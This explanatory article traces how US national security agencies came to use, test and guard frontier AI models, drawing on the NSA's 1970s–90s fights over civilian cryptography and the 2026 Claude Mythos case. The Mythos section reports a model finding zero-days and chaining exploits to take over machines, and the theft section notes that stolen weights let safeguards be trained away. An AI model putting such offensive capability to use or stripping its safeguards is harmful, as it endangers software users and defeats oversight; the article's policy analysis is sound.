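# How national security agencies' role in frontier AI changes as AI grows more capable

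## What national security agencies do, and why more capable AI concerns them

A national security agency is a state body that works in intelligence, defence or the protection of secrets. Such agencies paid for much of the early development of computers. By contrast, private companies build today's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and governments were at first onlookers and customers. The agencies' role changed quickly, and by the end of 2026 American agencies were using the companies' models, testing some of them, helping to guard them against foreign spies and, by some accounts, holding a few of them back. It is unclear whether the models' growing ability explains this change better than politics, contracts and bureaucratic rivalry do.

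### Codes, spies and soldiers

Signals-intelligence agencies collect and decode foreign communications. The best known is the US National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952. Its British counterpart is the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). Defence ministries and military commands plan and fight wars, and now also attack and defend computer networks. Counter-intelligence services look for foreign spies at home, which in the United States is mainly the job of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). These roles overlap. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and its director, a general, also leads the military's Cyber Command.

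The NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* describes signals intelligence as information from the electronic signals of foreign targets, including their communications, radars and weapons. The agency may gather information only on international terrorists and on foreign powers, organisations and persons. Collecting on Americans requires special procedures that the Attorney General has approved.

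The NSA breaks codes and also makes the codes that secure American weapons and military communications, as it explains in *Mission & Combat Support*. In 2004, its website presented both jobs as serving one goal, "information superiority," which meant using spying to gain an advantage over adversaries and protection to keep them from gaining one.

The two halves can conflict. A mathematician who finds a weakness in a common cipher has given the agency a way to read foreign messages, but American banks that use the same cipher are also exposed. Publishing the flaw lets everyone repair it, including adversaries, while keeping it secret leaves the banks vulnerable to any foreign service that also finds it. An AI model that is good at finding software flaws raises the same dilemma many times over.

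The agency also has powers that no company has. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, it can compel American communications providers to help it collect intelligence if a special court approves. According to the agency's *Operating Under Legal Authorities*, it is also "National Manager" for the government's national security systems, which makes it responsible for their cryptography and security.

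### Why private companies lead

During the Second World War, the US government commissioned and paid for the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs. It also built the project's secret plants and owned what they produced. Frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability existing at the time, are trained by companies, here called developers, mostly with money from investors and customers. The government is the only lawful buyer of an atomic bomb, whereas a model that can write software and answer questions has a very large market, which pays for developers' computers and salaries.

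*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where the state was involved from early on. One result of this difference is that the government knows less about frontier AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has pointed out that the government had direct knowledge of earlier technologies because it funded and helped develop them, whereas private companies hold the critical facts about frontier models.

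An AI model also differs from a bomb in that it can be copied. Training a model means adjusting a vast set of numbers, called weights, until it performs well, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable computers. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them, and nobody can undo the release of such an open-weight model.

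States protect their secrets by classifying them. Officials mark information according to how much harm its disclosure would do (in the United States, as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret), and only people whom the government has vetted and who need the information for their work may see it. This system suits government laboratories and contractors, but it is much less suited to a company whose engineers, without any clearance, may discover something that an intelligence agency would have kept secret.

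### Washington's position in 2024

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), signed on 24 October 2024, is a good record of where the agencies stood before the events of 2026. In it, his administration acknowledged that the shift to large, general models had happened "mostly outside of Government", and that much of the computing power and expertise lay in the private sector. The administration also classed model weights among the "critical technical artifacts" that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model.

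The memorandum divided testing among several agencies. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, a civilian office, became the developers' main point of contact and was to try to run unclassified tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether models could speed up hacking. The Department of Energy was to test for nuclear and radiological risks. Developers could decline the tests, and the government claimed no power to stop a release. Intelligence officials were to identify where foreign actors could most plausibly disrupt the AI supply chain. Agencies that used AI had to appoint chief AI officers, avoid a list of forbidden uses and apply minimum safeguards to "high impact" uses.

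On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum requires agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing fast adoption. NSPM-11 assigns several tasks to the NSA but none to Commerce, which had led the testing under Biden.

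### Five roles

"Involvement" can mean anything from a software subscription to state ownership, so it helps to separate the roles that an agency can take.

| Role | What the agency does | Who has the last word on the model |
|---|---|---|
| User | Runs a developer's model for its own work | The developer, within the contract |
| Tester | Examines a model for dangerous abilities, often before release | The developer, who learns the results |
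| Protector of secrets | Warns of spies, helps to vet staff and secure weights and buildings | The developer, with the agency's advice |
| Gatekeeper of releases | Delays, limits or blocks a release or a line of research | The state, by law or in practice |
| Director or owner of research | Sets the research programme or owns the laboratory | The state |

The largest step is from protector to gatekeeper, because the company no longer makes the decision. Real cases seldom fit a single role. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that "we want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that access could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government machines or receiving a model for security tests. In its experiments, the NSA both uses and tests Claude Mythos, a model that its developer,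 Anthropic, at first withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has the NSA's director decide which models need special scrutiny but rules out any compulsory licence, which leaves the agency somewhere between tester and gatekeeper.

How far the NSA already acts as a gatekeeper is disputed. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and sometimes slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime". He cited no named official and identified no model. Two days later the NSA replied that it "is not slowing down advances in technology", according to Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. This denial doesn't rule out delays to individual releases, because the agency may not regard such a delay as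 slowing technology.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* treats a single programme under direct government control as the far end of a range of government direction and ownership, which a government could reach without formally nationalising any company. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work.) As a smaller step, NSPM-11 provides for agencies to support joint security research that companies "cannot undertake alone". An agency that helps choose research topics has begun, in a small way, to direct research.

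### The argument from capability

Officials and analysts tend to give the case for a growing state role in pieces. Put together, it runs like this:

1. More capable models are more useful for spying and war.
2. They are more dangerous in the hands of hostile states, criminals and terrorists.
3. They are more worth stealing.
4. Only the state has the secret knowledge and the legal powers to respond.
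5. So the state will, or should, take a larger part as models improve.

Several sources describe more capable models as useful to national security agencies. Kosiba said that the NSA had used AI for decades and that "what these models can actually do" was the transformative change. *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's cybersecurity chief as saying that AI tools can speed up work that takes days or weeks. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, also lists support for cyber operations and military planning among the uses. Usefulness alone gives agencies a reason to buy these models but not to control who else has them, just as armies buy lorries and satellite pictures without deciding who else may buy them.

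Agencies have reason to care who else has a capable model because it could be dangerous in other hands. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) calls new models "national security events". He argues that attack is cheaper than defence in some fields. A designed virus, for example, may cost far less to make than to defend against. He also puts the average lag before open-weight models catch up with the frontier at three months. Such a short lag makes the danger more urgent, but it also means that holding back an American model may delay others only briefly, since an equivalent could soon be free to download anywhere.

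Theft is a more concrete worry, because a model's weights are a file that a thief can copy. Mahmood writes that no major developer could stop a sophisticated state from stealing its models, and that a thief could easily train away the safeguards. CSET likewise judges the leading American models vulnerable to theft by China. A rival can also copy a model's abilities without stealing the weights, by training its own model on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA warned that China-based companies were distilling American developers' models on an industrial scale.

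The claim that only the state can respond is the weakest of the four, because the state has exclusive powers but not exclusive knowledge. A company cannot compel testimony, prosecute a spy or forbid an export. As for knowledge, VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff for "red-teaming" top models, or attacking them on purpose to find their faults. Yet the Commerce Department's institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, had a head start in testing, and Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, notes that biological and chemical weapons are outside the NSA's expertise. He would have intelligence agencies help assess models but not run the assessments. Agencies can also lose expertise, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned that a political purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025 could weaken its ability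 to coordinate the new testing. Even where the state does know more, it can share what it knows with developers. CSET recommends that agencies give developers intelligence and security practices and get better information in return, which would make the agencies no more than testers and protectors.

The argument also skips a step, and Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, make it visible. They ask when a good or technology deserves attention from the top of the state, and answer with a rough formula:

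strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is economic or military value. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the firm or military branch making the decision, which will therefore do too much or too little if left alone. "Nationalization" here means the degree to which those side effects help one nation at the expense of another, not state ownership. Because the terms multiply, a low score on any of them makes the total low. Machine guns, for example, matter in war but score low on externality because markets supply them well enough. Frontier models therefore score high overall only if they are powerful and developers, left alone, would protect them too little for the nation's good. That is plausible for theft, since a company whose weights end up in a foreign military loses some business while the country bears most of the damage.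 The case is less obvious for ordinary military use, because developers already want to sell.

Ding and Dafoe's scheme also covers essential goods that a supplier can cut off, such as the Chilean nitrates that Germany lost to the British blockade in the First World War. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) examines frontier AI as a good of this kind, which the host state can withdraw from countries with no frontier developers of their own.

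### "Will" and "should"

The final step combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is a forecast that the state will take a larger part, which would be wrong if models improved and the agencies' role did not grow. The second, that the state should take a larger part, is a recommendation. It would be wrong if the larger role did more harm than good, even if that role were inevitable.

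Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, makes the strongest version of the forecast. He argues that every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that altered the power of states came under government authority, and that AI is following because of what it is, "not by design". This historical generalisation allows no exceptions, so one clear counterexample would disprove it. It is also vague about what counts as authority, since buying a model and owning the laboratory could both qualify.

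People who make the recommendation agree less than they seem to. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, Defense One (2026) reported in May; he wanted the agency to be a well-equipped user. Mahmood wants independent government testing, stronger protection against theft and tighter export controls, but less regulation of building. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues from the left that the companies should be expropriated, and part of his complaint is that they are embedding themselves in the security state. Adam Thierer opposes government control, arguing in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control, always with the same appeals to safety and security.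 That pattern is a reason to be suspicious of the appeals, but it does not show that they are wrong this time.

### Three rival explanations

Even if the agencies' role has grown as AI has become more capable, capability may not be the cause. A government may instead use security powers against a company because of a political conflict. In that case, equally capable models from companies on better terms with the government should not receive the same treatment. The most obvious possible example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models. However, in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), the command's chief AI officer said it meant to use the strongest models regardless of politics or even country of origin, which is evidence against the political explanation.

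A duller explanation, perhaps underrated for that reason, is that the state is acting as a large buyer. Large buyers want several suppliers and predictable service, and they dislike vendors that can switch the product off. Much of NSPM-11 fits this explanation. It directs agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or materially alter a system they depend on without the government's approval. It also directs them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. If this explanation is right, the state's demands should apply to the models it buys, whether or not they are the most capable, and should concern terms of use more than public releases.

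Agencies also compete for new tasks, which bring them staff, money and standing. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a three-way contest in 2026 between the Commerce Department, national security officials who wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate models before release, and pro-industry aides. Uren reports that in May, "sensitivity" in the White House led CAISI to take down a web page announcing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Such rivalry would move tasks from one office to another even without a leap in model capabilities, and the state as a whole would not necessarily do more.

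Advances in AI may change which agencies lead as well as enlarge their roles, so a reshuffle doesn't prove rivalry. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for technical experts considering government work, lists the Treasury as a leading agency, although it had very little to do with AI policy six months earlier. Horizon attributes the current lineup to frontier models having transformed hacking in particular, and expects that a comparable jump in biology would bring in different offices.

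## The precedent: the NSA and civilian cryptography, 1975 to 2000

Civilians had caught up with the NSA once before, in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. According to lectures the NSA gave its staff in 1981, the agency had a "near-monopoly" on the subject in the United States from the early 1950s until about 1970. After that, banks and computer makers began to need ciphers for ordinary business, and university mathematicians began to publish on them. The agency spent the next 25 years trying to keep its lead, but by 2000 it had lost most of its control over civilian work.

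### A 56-bit compromise

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, invited companies to submit a cipher for unclassified government data. A cipher scrambles a message according to a key, a string of ones and zeros, and in the ciphers of the time the recipient needed the same key to unscramble it. The bureau asked the NSA to help judge the entries, and they chose a design from IBM, which had supplied an earlier version to Lloyds Bank in London for cash machines. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

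The NSA's eavesdroppers had reason to dislike the project because, according to the agency's declassified history of the period, a strong public cipher could spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists, whose communications it wanted to intercept. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting the phone calls of the US government and defence firms on a large scale, and the officials who put protecting US communications first won the argument.

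They then looked for ways to limit the damage. A single official standard might displace competing ciphers, leaving the code-breakers fewer to deal with. Ideally, it would resist every attack except brute force (trying every key in turn), which would remain just possible for a very well-funded attacker. NSA staff therefore helped IBM strengthen the cipher's internal tables but urged the company to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. The two sides settled on 56.

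Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion. The longest possible search takes

time = number of keys ÷ keys tried per second

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried 88 billion keys a second. At that speed a full search takes about 819,000 seconds, or nine and a half days, and on average the right key turns up halfway through. EFF found the key to a test message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. Six months later the same machine, working with nearly 100,000 personal computers, needed only 22 hours and 15 minutes for another test, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*. A few bits more or less would have made a great difference:

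| Key length | Where it came up | Time to try every key at 88 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Usual export limit in the mid-1990s | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | The NSA's proposal to IBM | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | IBM's design before the bargaining | 6.6 years |

Nobody outside the agencies was known to have such a machine in the 1970s. At a workshop in 1976, the bureau's officials estimated that their existing computers would need 17,000 years per search. Most participants thought that a purpose-built machine would cost $10 million to $12 million and take between six months and ten years per search. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) gives these figures and reports that most of the scientists consulted considered DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years. They were right, but banks kept using it for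 more than twenty years. Richard George, an NSA official who had helped evaluate DES, said in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that the evaluators made no provision for a longer key because they never expected DES to last that long.

Critics suspected that the NSA had weakened DES and hidden a "trap door" in it. Inman, the agency's director, called the charge of tampering "totally false" in 1979. The evidence favours him on the trap door. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) notes that some of the agency's changes seem to have strengthened DES against a method of attack that few outsiders then knew. But his denial was at best misleading about the key size, since the Senate committee had already found that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient".

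### Warnings, secrecy orders and a failed bill

DES users had to share a key before they could exchange messages, which is awkward for strangers. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a solution called public-key cryptography. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private another key that unlocks it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced a practical version, RSA, whose security depends on how hard it is to recover two large prime numbers from their product. Government cryptologists had found the same technique five years earlier and still considered it secret. According to the NSA history, the agency had reviewed Rivest's grant application, but the wording was so general that the NSA "did not spot the threat".

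In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's work. He warned that cryptography fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American export rules for weapons. By his reading, even a talk inside the United States could count as an export, because foreigners might learn from it, and the speaker would need government approval first. Meyer gave only his home address, but *Science* reporters soon discovered that he worked for the NSA.

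Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that publishing was legal. He added that the university would defend Hellman in court but could not go to jail for him, as Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounted in Stanford's alumni magazine. Hellman presented his students' papers on their behalf at an IEEE symposium that October, and nobody prosecuted him. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative. He may have, but the agency was already considering using the arms rules to stop publication, and Meyer had been promoting the plan internally.

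Patent law gave the agency firmer powers. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention that a defence agency considers dangerous. Such orders were routine. By a U.S. Congress count, between 4,100 and 5,100 were in force at any time in the two decades before 1979. In 1978 the NSA used the Act against two civilian patent applications. One came from George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and the other from engineers in Seattle who wanted to sell a cheap voice scrambler.

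Davida faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he explained his invention to anyone but federal agents. The Patent Office gave him no reason and did not say whether he could appeal (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). After both cases reached the press, the government lifted Davida's order in June and the engineers' in October.

Officials within the NSA had disagreed about the scrambler. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal article on the dispute. Howard Rosenblum, a senior NSA official, argued that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The eavesdropping side still wanted an order, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security". By 1981, the NSA staff lectures cited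 "past insistence on patent secrecy for trivial devices" as an example of officials claiming irreparable harm where there was little or none.

Inman also sought a new law. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison for offenders. Congress never seriously considered it. President Carter, by contrast, had given the Commerce Department responsibility for protecting sensitive information unrelated to national security in November 1977. The NSA and Commerce fought over the boundary between their responsibilities for the rest of Carter's term.

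### Voluntary review

Persuasion worked better. Inman visited the University of California at Berkeley, where by his account he and the faculty talked past each other for an hour. Then a vice-chancellor asked his colleagues how they would deal with the problem if Inman was telling the truth. The meeting led to a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

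In 1981 the group agreed on a trial. The agency would invite authors to send it their papers when submitting them to journals, and it could then ask for cuts or a delay. An author who objected could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply. Hellman voted in favour. Only Davida dissented, partly because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

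Wallerstein reports that researchers had submitted about 46 papers by 1982. The NSA saw a security problem in only two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and the count leaves out any papers that researchers chose not to submit. In 1996 the National Research Council found that the agency had asked for few changes and that there was no lasting chilling effect on academic research. The council described the system as still in effect, but Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it broke down after about a decade, when the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

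The government could also influence research through grants. When Adleman applied to the National Science Foundation in 1980, the NSA offered to fund the work instead, and he protested because he feared it would be classified. The foundation funded him on condition that he let the government review any potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days before publication. MIT objected to the same clause in Rivest's grant and negotiated different wording.

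### The Clipper chip, Bernstein and the export rules

By the 1990s officials were also worried about losing the ability to wiretap. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES, and a mass market in such phones would have obstructed lawful eavesdropping. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA cipher. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would keep the means to recover each chip's key when it had authority to listen. Almost every written comment on the proposal opposed it. The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, but few private customers wanted a telephone whose calls the government could decrypt.

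Export controls lasted longer. In the mid-1990s most encryption products with keys above 40 bits counted as munitions, and an American company needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. The NSA and the FBI were still defending export limits against Microsoft and other firms in July 1997, according to Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997). The limits had not confined the technology to the United States, however. The NSA history cites a 1994 study that counted 1,952 encryption products in 33 countries.

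The same rules applied to Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. He sued, arguing that its source code (the text that a programmer writes) was speech. If so, the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which American courts presume unconstitutional. A district court agreed with him in 1996, and so did an appeal panel in 1999. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court ruled. This gave Bernstein most of what he wanted, but the case set no binding precedent.

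In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to sell mass-market encryption of any key length to most countries after a one-time review, and it largely freed published source code. The NSA had by then come to support looser rules, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), and its protective side was quietly working to improve the security of civilian networks. As civilian cryptography improved, government authority over it shrank. This is evidence against Grogan's claim that governments always gain authority over powerful dual-use technologies, unless a one-time export review is enough to qualify as authority.

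### Knowledge that is secret from birth

In nuclear physics, by contrast, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secret information called Restricted Data, which covers the manufacture and use of atomic weapons. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even a private scientist with no government funding. The NSA lectures mention some "half-hearted attempts" to claim that cryptography deserved similar treatment, but acknowledge that the public saw no comparable danger in it.

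The magazine *The Progressive* tested the born-secret rule in 1979, when it planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources. A federal district court blocked publication with an injunction. A newspaper then printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

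*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) asks whether a similar law could cover AI research. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying research and then blocking its publication would be a "classic" prior restraint. The government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the standard from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to what the bomb had already done. Mark and Scher found no comparable demonstration of AI's danger. They wrote before Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability would give a judge more concrete evidence, though probably not enough to justify banning a paper on training methods.

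They consider a licence for releasing models easier to defend, provided Congress authorises it. It would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify each refusal. They also think the First Amendment protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not weights, which only instruct a machine. They cite the *Bernstein* appeal as denying protection to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, but the panel left that question open. Their argument about weights therefore rests on an analogy, not a ruling.

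### What secrecy bought and what it cost

The best example of secrecy working comes from physics. In 1940, Leo Szilard persuaded physicists in the United States to withhold several papers, including one with a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Withholding that one paper may have delayed the Germans by years. This success depended on agreement within a small community of scientists and on a German mistake that nobody could have counted on.

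It is much harder to say what the NSA gained, because the agency doesn't disclose which messages it can read. The NSA lecturer told staff in 1981 that the agency was not breaking DES. On whether it could, he said, "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you." Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that open research had done less damage than he feared, because for years hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption. If he is right, weak demand for encryption protected the agency's sources at least as well as its own efforts did.

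The costs are easier to see. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* reports that American finance came to depend almost entirely on DES. By 1998 a small non-profit group could break the cipher. Inman changed his mind. In 2014, citing the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter, he said he would now ask how quickly researchers could provide ciphers to protect companies as well as the government. Publishing the standard also improved the science by giving civilian code-breakers a serious target to study. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* records that Diffie, whose work had alarmed the NSA, entered the agency's Cryptologic Hall of Honor in 2020.

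### How far the comparison with AI holds

One student with an ordinary computer could write Snuffle, but training a frontier model takes a vast number of specialised chips in data centres that are expensive and hard to hide. In this respect AI is closer to the atomic bomb, for which much of the basic science was public but only a state could build the plants needed to make one. A government can restrict chips or inspect data centres without restricting what people publish, an option the NSA did not have with cryptographers.

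The advantage weakens once training is over, because a file of weights can spread as easily as a cipher. Computing also gets cheaper. In 1976, experts estimated that a DES search would cost $10 million or more. In 1998, one cost less than $250,000 and was far faster than most of them had expected. A rule that relies on the expense of training would weaken in the same way, although frontier training may keep moving to larger machines.

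Wallerstein cautioned in 1982 that voluntary review of research papers suited cryptography for unusual reasons. The field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject because it practised it, and problem papers were rare. AI research is far too large for the same approach. Reviewing only the papers of the few frontier developers would be more practical, especially as they already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, but it would not bind foreign laboratories or university researchers. The 2026 request to pause research on breaking encryption raised the same question of who would have to agree.

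## Claude Mythos: intelligence agencies as users of a private model

The NSA knew more about codes than IBM did when it helped the company with its cipher in the 1970s, but by 2026 the agency needed help from a private company. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that could find and attack weaknesses in software better than almost any human. Within two weeks, journalists were reporting that the NSA, whose work includes breaking into foreign computers, was using the model.

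### What the model could do

Nearly all software contains mistakes. Security researchers call a mistake a vulnerability if it lets an outsider crash a machine, steal data or take control. To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a sequence of inputs that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't know about.

Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a common video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the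 Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general ability to write and reason about code. If that is right, any developer that makes a model better at programming will also make it better at hacking, even without intending to.

Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to offer similarly capable models widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. In the meantime it set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable models. The project gave the Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million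 of free use. When a flaw had no repair ready, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that hides the flaw but lets the company prove later that it knew of it. The programme grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and in October Anthropic moved its members into a broader scheme with three levels of access for security professionals.

### How big the jump was

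Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, so outside checks matter. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state testing body, found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The fullest review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which the research group Epoch AI published in June 2026. It treats finding flaws and writing exploits as separate abilities.

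To compare models on exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single score and fitted a straight line to models' progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this line, though the estimate is rough, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead. Some sceptics had judged the two models equal, but Epoch AI explains that these sceptics had relied on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models were already near the maximum score.

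The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also brought a surge of spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. The project's leader saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms, since a model that can write a working exploit can check that a flaw is real.

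This is good evidence that more capable models are more dangerous in hostile hands, because criminals often learn of a flaw when its fix is published but lack an exploit for it. It is weaker evidence that Mythos was uniquely dangerous. Finley (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that more than 100 security experts told the government in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good".

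Anthropic's restrictions also could not keep the ability from rivals for long. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, estimate that China's AI is seven to eight months behind the American frontier. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says most assessments hold that China either already has such models or will have them in slightly less than a year. A delay of several months is long enough to repair a great deal of software if the people responsible for it work quickly.

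### The NSA as a customer

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. By then the Department of Defense, the NSA's parent agency, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. The article didn't make clear what the NSA was doing with the model, but most other organisations that had it were scanning their own systems for flaws. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands.

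By late May, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the NSA to keep using an Anthropic model as a way around a chip shortage, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which were scarce in the intelligence agencies' classified data centres, whereas Mythos could also run on the previous generation. OpenAI's Pentagon contract also did not cover the NSA. The White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for chips and facilities, but Congress had not yet agreed to it, and new classified data centres take a long time to build.

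Officials said Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract for the NSA. The contract would keep the model away from Americans' data and left out the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon had demanded. The spy agencies were comfortable with such limits because the law already restricts what they may collect on Americans.

The NSA kept using Mythos while its own department was fighting the supplier, which it probably would not have done for a mediocre product. This episode therefore supports the claim that more capable models are more useful to intelligence agencies, although Mythos appealed to the NSA partly because it ran on hardware the agency could get.

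There is little evidence that agencies have used Mythos to spy. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, helping it to use and customise Mythos for offensive operations. The newspaper's anonymous sources expected the model to be useful for entering networks in countries such as China or Iran, but didn't know whether the engineers were helping with any live operation.

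### The tests on classified systems

More is known about a defensive use. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* points out that Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of models before release, which the example supported.

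An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a narrower account, Finley reported. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing, and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which does not mean it could exploit them that quickly. A US official also told *The Economist*'s defence editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

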